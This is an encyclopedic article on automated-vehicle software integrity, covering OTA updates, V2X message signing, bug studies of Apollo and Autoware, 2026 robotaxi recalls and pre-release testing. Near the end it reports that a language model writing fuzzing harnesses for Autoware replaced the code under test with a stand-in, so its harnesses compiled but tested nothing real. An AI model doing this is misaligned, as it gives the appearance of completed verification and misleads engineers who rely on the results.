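# Software integrity and cybersecurity of automated vehicles, their over-the-air updates and their V2X messages

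## The software, update channel and radio messages of an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive all or part of a trip without a person at the controls. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions. Robotaxis, the best-known use of an ADS, receive new software by radio through over-the-air (OTA) updates, as many new cars do. Some cars also use vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, exchanging short radio messages directly with other road users and roadside equipment. Software has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorization. Cybersecurity is the wider work of keeping attackers from altering, forging or blocking the software and data a vehicle depends on. Much of the evidence in this field comes from connected cars with human drivers and does not always apply to driverless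 ones.

### One pedestrian, from the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical chain of software that handles this. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module compares that data with a stored map to determine the vehicle's exact position. Perception identifies objects in the data, in this case a person at a certain position, moving left at walking pace. Prediction forecasts where the person will be over the next several seconds. Planning computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

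In Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, one more module passes those commands to the vehicle hardware and returns information about the chassis. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the design of another open-source system, has much the same order. Its map feeds localisation, perception and planning, so an error in the map can affect all three. Errors in one module also affect the modules after it. If perception misses a pedestrian, even a flawless planner can plan a path through the spot where the pedestrian stands.

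Commercial systems have been moving away from this division. In an end-to-end design, one neural network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to 2024, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in its Full Self-Driving software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road features as intermediate results. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer applies physics-based limits and traffic laws, and is itself partly AI. The shift matters for software integrity because much of the vehicle's behaviour now depends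 on millions of trained numbers, which no reviewer can read line by line, and one update can replace them all.

### The networks in the car and the servers behind it

Cars contain many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), each with a job such as braking, steering or running the entertainment screen. A conventional car has about 100 of them, according to *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025). A shared cable system called the Controller Area Network (CAN) links them through a central gateway at up to 5 megabits per second. Newer designs have fewer, more powerful ECUs, each serving one zone of the car, and connect them to a central computer over automotive Ethernet at up to 10 gigabits per second. When such a car brakes, the zone's ECU gathers data from nearby sensors and sends it to the central computer, which calculates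 the braking force and returns a command. The ECU turns that command into signals for the brake hardware. This layout makes updates far easier, but it also puts many functions on shared software, where one weakness can affect several of them.

Another computer, the telematics unit, connects the car over the mobile network to the manufacturer's or operator's servers, called the backend. Updates usually arrive over this connection. According to Sghaier and colleagues, suppliers write new software, the manufacturer integrates it and uploads it to its servers, and the vehicles download it. The same channel delivers security patches, new features and configuration changes, which can alter how a vehicle behaves as much as new code can.

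Robotaxis can also have a link to human agents. When a Waymo vehicle meets a confusing scene, its ADS can ask a remote agent for information. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these agents do not drive or continuously watch the vehicles, and that the ADS can use or reject what they send. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 40 km/h, a car travels nearly three metres in 250 milliseconds, before the agent can begin to respond. The link is not meant for emergencies such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and it would be too slow for them.

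Whether "advice" is the right word is disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal, too, has for decades been only one computer input among many, yet the person pressing it is plainly a driver. For security, the legal label matters less than the worst harm false advice could cause if the onboard checks let it through. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* reports that at a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey called the arrangement a tremendous cybersecurity vulnerability, and Waymo's Mauricio Peña replied that nobody can hack into the vehicle and drive it remotely. His reply addresses remote hijacking but not tampered advice, for which he referred only in general terms to the company's risk assessments.

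Outside data enters an automated vehicle as software updates, maps, settings, remote advice and, if the vehicle has the equipment, V2X messages. Waymo states on an undated cybersecurity page that the onboard maps and the computing that determines the vehicle's movements are protected from its wireless systems. The separation cannot be complete, because the company also continuously updates its maps and regularly deploys new versions of its driving software. There must be some path from the backend to the driving computer, and the vehicle's security depends on the checks along that path.

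### What V2X messages contain and who uses them

V2X differs from the other inputs because the car has usually had no previous contact with the sender. A car may receive messages from hundreds of vehicles of other makes and has a fraction of a second to use them. Four kinds of message matter most.

| Content | North American name | European name | What a receiver may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's position, speed and heading | Basic safety message | Cooperative awareness message | Warn of a collision course; predict the sender's path |
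| Hazards such as ice, a crash or road works | Traveler information message | Decentralized environmental notification message | Warn the driver; slow down or change route |
| Traffic-light state and timing, with a map of the junction | Signal phase and timing (SPaT) and MAP messages | SPATEM and MAPEM | Warn of running a red light; adjust the approach speed |
| Objects that the sender's own sensors have detected | Sensor data sharing message | Collective perception message | Warn of a hidden pedestrian; add the object to the vehicle's own picture |

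Vehicles send some V2X messages constantly. In *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026) simulated these messages for more than 100,000 vehicles whose movements came from drone recordings of German roads. Each simulated car sent a message of 85 or 285 bytes every 0.1 to 1 second, depending on how its position, speed and heading changed. The radio channel could handle this load in the simulation.

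The last kind in the table would help with the pedestrian behind the van. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from 5GAA, an association of car makers and telecommunications companies, reports a road demonstration in which two vehicles shared sensor data and a warning appeared about a pedestrian at an obstructed junction. An automated vehicle could use such data directly in its predictions. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists better forecasts as a benefit of sharing motion data between vehicles.

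Most V2X applications so far only warn a human. *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), collects results from trials of such warnings. In Columbus, Ohio, alerts on a heads-up display raised the share of drivers who kept to the speed limit in school zones from 18% to 56%. In Cleveland, pedestrian alerts cut bus drivers' reaction time from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds. Other applications control infrastructure, such as by turning a traffic light green for an approaching snowplough. Applications that control the vehicle itself are rarer, and the evidence for them comes largely from simulation. In one simulation of a Houston road, coordinating vehicles and signals halved the delay from stops. The difference between warning and control matters for security because a driver can check a false warning and ignore it, whereas a vehicle that brakes automatically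 may act on a false message before the driver can check it.

### How far V2X has spread by 2026

V2X in the United States is still mostly limited to pilot sites. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million federal programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah, each of which must show that its system works safely and securely before the next phase of funding. Texas held its demonstration in July 2026 and Utah in August, and Arizona's was planned for later in the year. Atlanta had already opened a district that 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"* (2025) describes as the country's first of its type.

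The United States is also moving its V2X radios from an older short-range standard, DSRC, to C-V2X, which is derived from mobile phone technology. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the technical rules for the change in its *Second Report and Order* (2024). Radios that use one standard cannot receive signals from the other. Roadside units that use DSRC must stop operating on December 14, 2026, under the timetable that the FCC (2025) confirmed.

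Europe has more V2X-equipped cars on the road. Toyota engineer Juan Alamo cited 2.5 million equipped vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units at a session that Traffic Technology Today covered in April 2026. That is only about one percent of the cars in the European Union. C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025), from a joint programme of European road authorities, describes a mix of short-range radio (a European relative of DSRC) and ordinary 4G and 5G networks. China has chosen C-V2X, and 5GAA has promoted an event in Shanghai on deployment there, including newer 5G equipment. Such promotional material is enough to confirm the choice of radio but is a poor guide to how many Chinese cars use it.

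Current robotaxis do not appear to rely on V2X messages. Waymo's 2026 account of its driving inputs lists cameras, lidar, radar and maps, and Tesla's robotaxi, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, perceives the road with cameras alone. A company could fit a V2X radio without advertising it, but the published designs do not make safe driving depend on one. For now, the more important ways for an attacker to get into a robotaxi are its updates, maps, settings and remote advice. V2X security matters mainly for human-driven cars today and will matter for automated ones later.

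### How a receiver checks where data came from

Updates and V2X messages depend on the same few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file or message of any length into a number of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same number. A digital signature is a value the sender computes from the hash with a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

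In a simplified example, a roadside unit at a work zone needs to broadcast "lane 2, limit 50", which it encodes as 250.

1. The hash is the remainder after division by 33. For 250 that is 19.
2. The unit's private key is 7. It raises 19 to the 7th power and again takes the remainder after division by 33, which gives the signature, 13. It sends 250 and 13 together.
3. A passing car has the public key, 3. It computes 13³ = 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19, and then hashes the 250 it received, which also gives 19. The numbers match and the car accepts the message.

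If someone changes the limit to 80 on the way, the car hashes 280, gets 16 and rejects the message. This toy scheme is easy to break. "Lane 2, limit 83" also hashes to 19, so a forger could attach the old signature to it, and the numbers are small enough to work out the private key by hand. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. Real keys are so long that today's computers cannot derive the private key from the public one.

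An attacker could still make a new pair of keys, sign a false message and claim to be the road authority. A certificate prevents this. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a holder with certain permissions, such as a roadside unit that may announce lane closures. The car has held the certificate authority's own public key since it left the factory. The authorities, their certificates and the rules for issuing and withdrawing them make up a public-key infrastructure. The North American one for V2X is the Security Credential Management System.

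In the example, the matching hash shows integrity, meaning that nobody altered the message on the way. The certificate shows authenticity, meaning that the message comes from the source it names. Neither shows freshness. An attacker could record the message on Monday and replay it on Friday, after the crew has left, and every calculation would still come out right. The signed content must therefore include a time or a counter for the receiver to check. Signatures also cannot ensure availability, which means that data arrives when the vehicle needs it. Availability can be lost through radio jamming or through neglect, such as letting certificates expire, which USDOT lists among the recurrent problems that hinder V2X messages in real deployments.

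### Safety, security and three routes to failure

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against harm from faults, bad design and situations that the system handles poorly, and "security" to mean protection against harm that someone tries to cause. A pedestrian is in equal danger whether a programming error or an intruder stops the brake command from arriving, but protection against each requires different evidence. Testing can estimate how often a fault will appear in normal traffic, but not how often an attacker will trigger it, because an attacker looks for the rare conditions under which the system fails and creates them on purpose. Safety and security can also conflict, because every check on a message takes time and could delay braking.

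An automated vehicle can fail through its software or data in three ways. Its code may be wrong from the start. For example, the perception system may lose track of a pedestrian partly hidden by a van. An update may also break code that worked, which engineers call a regression. Software tuned to brake less often for shadows, for instance, may then brake too late for people. Finally, an attacker may alter the software or feed the vehicle false data.

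A valid signature shows where an update or message came from, but not that it is correct. A manufacturer signs faulty code and harmful updates with the same key as good ones, and the vehicle installs them all. Similarly, if a work-zone crew typed a speed limit of 80 instead of 50, the roadside unit would sign the wrong limit and every passing car would accept it. Signatures also don't stop an attacker who has stolen a signing key, which is why update frameworks such as Uptane spread trust over several keys and servers.

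## How coding errors become driving failures

People use "software error" for at least four different faults. A programmer may have made a mistake in the code. The code may match its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Two functions may each work as intended but conflict with each other. Or a learned component, such as a neural network, may misread a scene. All four can cause the same wrong movement, such as driving into a closed lane, but they need different repairs and different checks. A test that compares code with its specification can catch a programmer's mistake, but it will pass code that correctly implements a bad specification.

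### Four faults and the movements they cause

A mistake in the code can be as small as one wrong name. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a repair to a program that stored two sets of signals, one from the vehicle's own perception and one from outside. When the perception data became too old, the program should have deleted it, but it deleted the outside data instead. If the old data included a green light that had since turned red, the vehicle could drive into the junction on red.

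*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault that stopped a vehicle in simulation. The researchers ran Autoware in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They bypassed Autoware's perception module and gave the rest of the software the true position of every object, so none of the failures came from misread sensor data. In a small roundabout, another car edged slightly towards Autoware's path as it entered. An error occurred while Autoware was computing a new path to keep its distance, and the vehicle stayed stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, so tests of single modules would probably have missed it. The Autoware developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

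The same tests exposed a missing requirement. Autoware's vehicle had a green light to turn left, and another car was approaching from the side, where the light was red. Autoware's prediction module does not use traffic lights, so it forecast that the other car would cross the junction at its current speed. The planner therefore yielded, and the vehicle stopped in the junction and blocked traffic. The code did what its designers intended, and the Autoware manual lists the behaviour as a known limitation.

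Autoware's planner seems to have a larger gap of this kind in how it handles pedestrians. Autoware hit no one in the 50 tests with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of tests with someone crossing elsewhere. It had perfect information about the pedestrian's position in both situations, so the planner most likely lacked adequate rules for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It is debatable whether some other crashes involved a fault at all. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it reacted to an aggressive driver only after that driver's car had entered its path, and several crashes followed. Liu and colleagues accept that a vehicle with the right of way may choose not to yield, but argue that it should be more careful with a driver who shows no intention of stopping.

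A conflict between functions is harder to find, because engineers can test each function alone and see nothing wrong. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 bugs in how components of robots and drones interact. The bugs came from ten projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that Autoware also uses. In one case, a user's request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle. Some of these bugs are ordinary mistakes at the boundary between components, such as a misspelled channel name that stops one component from receiving another's data. Others involve code that is correct in its original setting but not in a new one, such as control code that moves a different robot wrongly because its hardware responds differently.

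*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works with many car models. The interface with those models accounted for 31% of the bugs, more than planning and control at 26%. Functions in a driverless car can also conflict over priority. If one function steers away from a hazard, another keeps the car out of a closed lane, and the car cannot do both, the software has to rank them.

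A failure in a learned component can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A neural network trained on thousands of pictures of roadworks may still fail on an arrangement of cones unlike any of them. If it classifies a closed lane as open, the planner can send the car into that lane at full speed. Engineers usually repair such a fault by adding examples and retraining the network. Retraining changes weights that also determine the network's behaviour in other scenes, so the repair can cause a regression there.

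Autoware would need more than better perception to be safe. Even with perfect information about the objects around it, it crashed about once every 330 miles in about 3,500 simulated laps, while the average driver in Michigan crashes about once every 330,000 miles. But Autoware is a poor guide to commercial systems. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving passed all ten of Liu and colleagues' tests on the physical track, including five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road.

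### What the bug records of Apollo and Autoware show

Most statistics on driving-software bugs come from Apollo and Autoware, because their developers make repairs in public. Garcia, Feng and colleagues published the first large study, *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, in 2020. They searched 16,851 code changes dating up to July 2019 for repairs. Two team members separately examined each repair and classified the bug's cause, symptom and component. They found 499 bugs, with 13 root causes and 20 kinds of symptom.

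| Root cause | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 74 | 65 | 139 |
| Incorrect configuration, mostly for building or installing the software | 34 | 102 | 136 |
| Incorrect documentation | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| Wrong value given to a variable | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Faulty condition, such as "greater than" instead of "less than" | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Numerical error | 14 | 15 | 29 |
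| Missing check of a condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Misuse of memory | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Everything else | 21 | 13 | 34 |

Of the 499 bugs, 81 stopped the software from building and 49 were errors in manuals and code comments, so none of these could affect how a car moved. Another 140, or 28%, directly affected driving. The most common problem among them was speed control (42 bugs), followed by trajectories (30) and position in the lane (25). The planning component contained 90 of the 140. Misuse of memory and bad timing between parallel processes, both classic programming faults, caused 21 bugs, but only two of those affected driving. A further 53 bugs made the software itself crash, and it is rarely clear from the reports what the vehicle would have done next.

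The largest category, incorrect algorithms, is also the vaguest. Garcia and colleagues used it for faulty logic that no single smaller correction could fix, and the average fix took 104 lines of code. The category could include bugs from programmers misunderstanding a good design as well as bugs from code that correctly followed a bad one. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 499 bugs came from wrong requirements.

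Garcia also worked on the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of 1,331 bug fixes made up to November 2023. They attributed about two thirds of the fixes to incorrect algorithms, compared with 28% in 2020. The software may have matured, leaving fewer installation problems and more driving problems, but the samples also differ. The newer sample has three times as many fixes from Autoware as from Apollo and includes only those confined to a single file.

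Planning was again the main source of problems. Changes to path planning made up 23% of the repair patterns that Chen and colleagues identified, and corrections to how data passes through the system made up 14%. Among specific repairs, 98 changed how the vehicle avoids obstacles, 88 how it stops or parks and 76 how it controls speed, while only 29 changed object detection. The low count for object detection does not show that neural networks seldom misread scenes, because retraining a network may not be recorded as a code correction. End-to-end designs will make such counts even less useful, because they have no separate planning module whose bugs can be counted.

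### Working back from the movement to the cause

Engineers usually start with a vehicle that has done something wrong and have to find out why. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) examines this work at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless mining trucks. A typical incident report records only what someone saw, such as a truck stopping unexpectedly. The reported time may be several minutes after the fault began, but automated log analysis requires the start time to within a few seconds. A few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of recordings. The symptom may appear in the driving software when the cause is in a sensor, a delay between modules, a wrong setting or an outside service.

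A group of AI agents investigated 12 past incidents, with each agent using a different method to find the cause. The group's three best explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. Explaining the failure was harder than finding the file. Two human experts who knew how the company had repaired each fault judged whether any of the three explanations was right. One accepted an explanation in nine cases, the other in only four. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the disagreement suggests that experts can differ on the cause of a driving failure even after engineers have fixed it.

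### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Outsiders have much less information. Their best evidence on commercial robotaxis often comes from safety recalls, in which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and repairs it, sometimes with a software update. In the United States, the manufacturer describes the defect in a public filing with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation ADS, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver.

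The first events occurred in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. Waymo vehicles failed to recognise ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered freeway construction zones. The closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operation learned of closures and responded to them.

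In a different kind of failure on May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

Waymo says that in the May events the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a conflict between functions. Moving away from a hazard and staying out of a coned-off lane are both normally right, but the software ranked them badly. This could equally be called a wrong requirement, since the ranking must come from a rule that somebody wrote or examples that somebody chose. The second cause is a misreading, probably by a learned component, although Waymo does not identify the part that failed.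 The two would look identical from the roadside, and only the vehicle's internal records could show whether the ADS had identified the zone before driving into it.

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall the vehicles and began installing new software on June 16. It began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 every affected vehicle had the update. Waymo's original filing of June 17 described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. The amended filing of July 2 explains that the new software is better at recognising construction zones and gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, which addresses both stated causes. The software also slows the vehicle when the ADS detects that it may be in a construction zone. The lower speed can reduce the harm from a future misreading, even if the car detects its mistake only after passing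 the cones. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for vehicles that enter a freeway construction zone. The filing mentions no collision in any of the events.

### Four other recalls from 2026

Three more robotaxi recalls from the same year involved flooded roads in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), smoke in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) and lane changes in Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). General Motors (GM) also recalled human-driven electric cars for a braking fault, according to Daily Voice's *Dangerous Defects Force Huge Recall Of GM Vehicles* (2026).

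| Recall | Vehicles | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | Deep water across a lane on a faster road | Limits on where and in what weather the vehicles drive; final remedy still in development in May |
| Zoox, smoke | 105 | Heavy smoke, particularly at an active emergency scene | Software update, released on July 15 |
| Avride, lane changes | 223 | A vehicle close by in the next lane | Updates that restrict sideways movements, on all vehicles by April 27; a later update adds a collision warning |
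| GM, brakes | 67,380 | Light braking in a sharp, slow turn over a bump or dip | Software update |

On April 20, an empty Waymo vehicle on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle but not to water that can make a car lose control, so the fault looks more like a wrong requirement than a perception error. Waymo's first repair, made the same day, worked around the decision to drive on by using maps and weather-related controls to keep vehicles away from faster roads where flooding was likely. NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requires it to amend its filing to describe the final remedy.

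The Zoox case is closer to a misreading. On June 20 an empty robotaxi entered a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and had no cones around it. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed with guidance from a remote worker. When Zoox first filed the recall on July 8, it said it had found no similar events.

Avride's vehicles had an operator in the driver's seat, but the ADS could move them sideways with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. The company attributes this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the ADS makes inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". That description would fit almost any of the four faults.

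A fault in some of GM's Cadillac and Chevrolet models could make the brakes briefly stop working. TechRadar's *GM issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs* reports 20 minor incidents, two of them with minor injuries. The fault appeared only when drivers did three everyday things at once at low speed: brake lightly, turn sharply and cross a bump. That suggests a conflict between functions, though a simple coding mistake could have the same effect.

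Repairs also reach privately owned cars more slowly than company-owned ones. Carter (2026) explains in *GM Recalls Over 67,000 Chevy Blazer EVs And Cadillac Lyriqs, Vistiqs* that GM sends the new software over the air only to owners who have opted in, and that the others must visit a dealer. In an earlier recall, GM had to repair 21,469 vehicles whose anti-lock braking system could activate unexpectedly and cause a loss of braking. General Motors' *Recall Quarterly Report 24V589* (2026) shows that 165 of them still lacked the repair in July 2026, almost two years after GM began notifying owners. Waymo, which owns its fleet, needed two weeks to update every vehicle in the construction-zone recall.

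### What recall filings leave out

Recall filings describe what a vehicle did but seldom what was wrong in its code. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause, but Waymo left it blank in both its construction-zone and flooded-road filings, and so did Zoox. The only information about the causes of Waymo's construction-zone failures comes from its descriptions of the defect and the events. Nobody outside these companies can sort their recalls into the four kinds of fault with much confidence. Fuller answers would help, but the two experts disagreed about mining trucks, which suggests that such answers would not settle every case.

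Official documents can leave it unclear which software had the fault. Avride's recall filing covers every version before the one released on July 14, 2026. NHTSA's letter about the same recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), refers only to versions before RC-01-05, which Avride released in January.

The number of vehicles in a recall reflects the size of the fleet more than the danger. Waymo's filing describes 13 cases of vehicles entering construction zones, but the recall covered all 3,871 vehicles because they had the same software defect. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles after a single event, and would have recalled about 37 times as many if its fleet had been the size of Waymo's. Adding recalls together is also misleading, since many Waymo vehicles must be in both of the company's recalls. The filings do not give the miles driven, so they cannot show how often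 a fault occurs.

Recalls also depend on mandatory reporting and on whether anyone follows up the reports. Avride had released its main corrections by March 26 and finished installing them on April 27, but it did not file a recall until August 19. In between, NHTSA opened an investigation because of crash reports that companies operating automated vehicles must submit. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) counts 16 crashes, with one alleged minor injury, and NHTSA staff reviewed video of each. Avride's safety board decided to file only after the company had re-examined these incidents to answer NHTSA's questions. Without the mandatory crash reports, the public might never have learned of the fault, which Avride says it had already repaired.

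## How the software is checked before release

A change to a vehicle's software normally goes through several checks before release, starting with the cheapest. A few lines of code that limit a steering command to 30 degrees either way can illustrate what each check can catch. If the command is above 30, the code sets it to 30, and if it is below −30, to −30. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) uses code like this to illustrate a fault that is easy to overlook. A program can produce a value called "not a number" (NaN), for example by dividing zero by zero. NaN is neither above 30 nor below −30, so the code passes it on towards the steering.

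| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code, which the tool reads but does not run | The tool's rules match nothing in the code | Missing checks, wrong requirements |
| Unit tests | Chosen inputs to one function | The function gives the expected output for those inputs | Other inputs, conflicts between functions |
| Fuzzing | Very many generated inputs | None of them caused a failure that the tool can detect | Wrong results without a crash |
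| Scenario simulation | Virtual roads, traffic and weather | The vehicle broke no rule in those scenarios | Slightly different scenarios, quirks of real sensors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The real computer, with simulated signals | The software runs correctly and on time on that computer in those tests | Anything the simulated signals leave out |
| Road tests | A real vehicle in traffic | The failure rate is probably below some limit | Rare events |
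| Formal verification | A model, a property and assumptions | The property holds for every input in the model | Everything outside the model and the property |
| Runtime monitor | Commands and sensor data during driving | The current command obeys the monitor's rules | Errors in data that the monitor also relies on |

### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require

Car makers organise much of this work around two international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which an electronic system does not do what its designers intended. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause, such as a loss of braking. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D requiring the most thorough design and testing. Hazards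 in a driverless car tend to get high levels because nobody is there to take over. The standard sets numerical limits for random hardware failures, such as a worn chip failing, but not for software, because a bug causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The Zoox robotaxi that drove into a smoke-filled fire scene is probably an example, since no part of it is known to have broken. Engineers have to look for weaknesses in the specification, sensors and algorithms, and for conditions, such as smoke, that can turn those weaknesses into hazards. They can address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or keeping the vehicle away from them. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios until the company can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company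 has to set and justify the threshold for acceptable risk itself.

The first standard covers coding mistakes, and the second covers cases where the vehicle misreads a scene. Neither covers attacks, which fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### Coding rules and static analysis

Coding rules ban constructions that a programming language allows but that often lead to mistakes. For example, the MISRA rules, common in the car industry, forbid functions that call themselves, because such functions can use up the computer's memory. Static analysis tools automatically check code against such rules and search for other suspicious patterns.

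These tools can also check the ordinary code around a neural network. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a trial of one such tool on YOLO, a network that detects objects in images. The tool found ways to make the code more robust without changing what it does, but it could not evaluate the trained numbers that determine what the network recognises.

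Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the analysis tool CodeQL on several versions of Apollo, Autoware and the simulator AirSim. About 60% of the findings were possible integer overflows, in which a number too large for the bits that store it wraps around to a small one. For example, Autoware checks whether a rectangle fits inside an image by adding the position of its left edge to its width. If that sum overflows, a rectangle that is far too wide could pass the check. Weaknesses often stayed in the code for more than six months. The researchers reported six weaknesses to the developers, and the Autoware team fixed its two within a month.

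CodeQL did much worse in a test against faults that developers had already found. Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman searched 7,561 later changes to Autoware for security-related repairs, and used these to identify 46 weaknesses in the older code. They ran four static analysis tools on that code. CodeQL and two others found none of the 46, although the researchers had written extra rules about automated driving for CodeQL and one of the others. The fourth tool, cppcheck, found one and raised 1,301 alerts.

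Language models found more of the weak places. The best combination of model and prompt found 76% of them, but only about 15% of its 351 findings matched one. Some of the other findings may be real weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The 76% also reflects lenient matching, because any finding within ten lines of a weak place counted. The same number of findings at random lines in the same code would have matched 38% of the weak places. The sample was also unusually rich in faults, since 41 of its 161 functions were chosen because they contained a known one.

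Static analysis is worst at finding faults where something is missing. Haque and colleagues list 18 types of weakness in driving software and conclude that six can't be written as rules. One is using sensor data without checking its age. Another is mixing up units or coordinate systems, because metres and feet look the same in arithmetic. A rule can detect missing NaN checks, but it will flag the steering code along with many harmless functions, such as one that only writes a log.

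### Unit tests and coverage

In a unit test, a developer runs one function with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the lines run, and branch coverage tracks whether each decision has gone both ways. At level D, ISO 26262 also strongly recommends a stricter measure for decisions with several conditions. For example, if a car should brake when an obstacle is near and the car is moving, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

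Two tests give the steering code full coverage. One checks that an input of 50 gives 30, and the other that −50 gives −30. Both pass, and together they run every line and take both decisions each way, but the NaN fault is still there. Coverage can show developers which code they have not tested, but it does not show them which inputs they forgot to test.

Code coverage is even less informative for neural networks, because a single image runs nearly all of a network's code. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) compares unit tests to measuring a network's accuracy on data it did not see in training. But high average accuracy can hide a serious gap. A network may recognise 99% of the pedestrians in a test set and still miss most of those in wheelchairs.

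### Fuzzing

Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs, often by altering earlier inputs that reached new parts of the code. The fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure. The simplest sign is a crash, and developers often add checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. A fuzzer might soon try NaN on the steering code, but the program would not crash, so the fuzzer would report nothing unless someone had added a check that the result lies between −30 and 30. More generally, logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes.

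Fuzzing one part of a driving system separately is also hard, because someone has to write a harness, a small program that sets up the function and passes inputs to it. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), two language models wrote harnesses for 740 places in Autoware where outside data might reach safety-relevant code. Of the first attempts that failed to compile, 80% failed because of a bad connection to the rest of Autoware. All of the better model's harnesses eventually compiled, but largely because it had replaced the code under test with a stand-in. All 37 crashes came from a stand-in, and fuzzing confirmed none of the suspected weaknesses. These results don't show that Autoware is safe, because the fuzzer hardly ran the real code.

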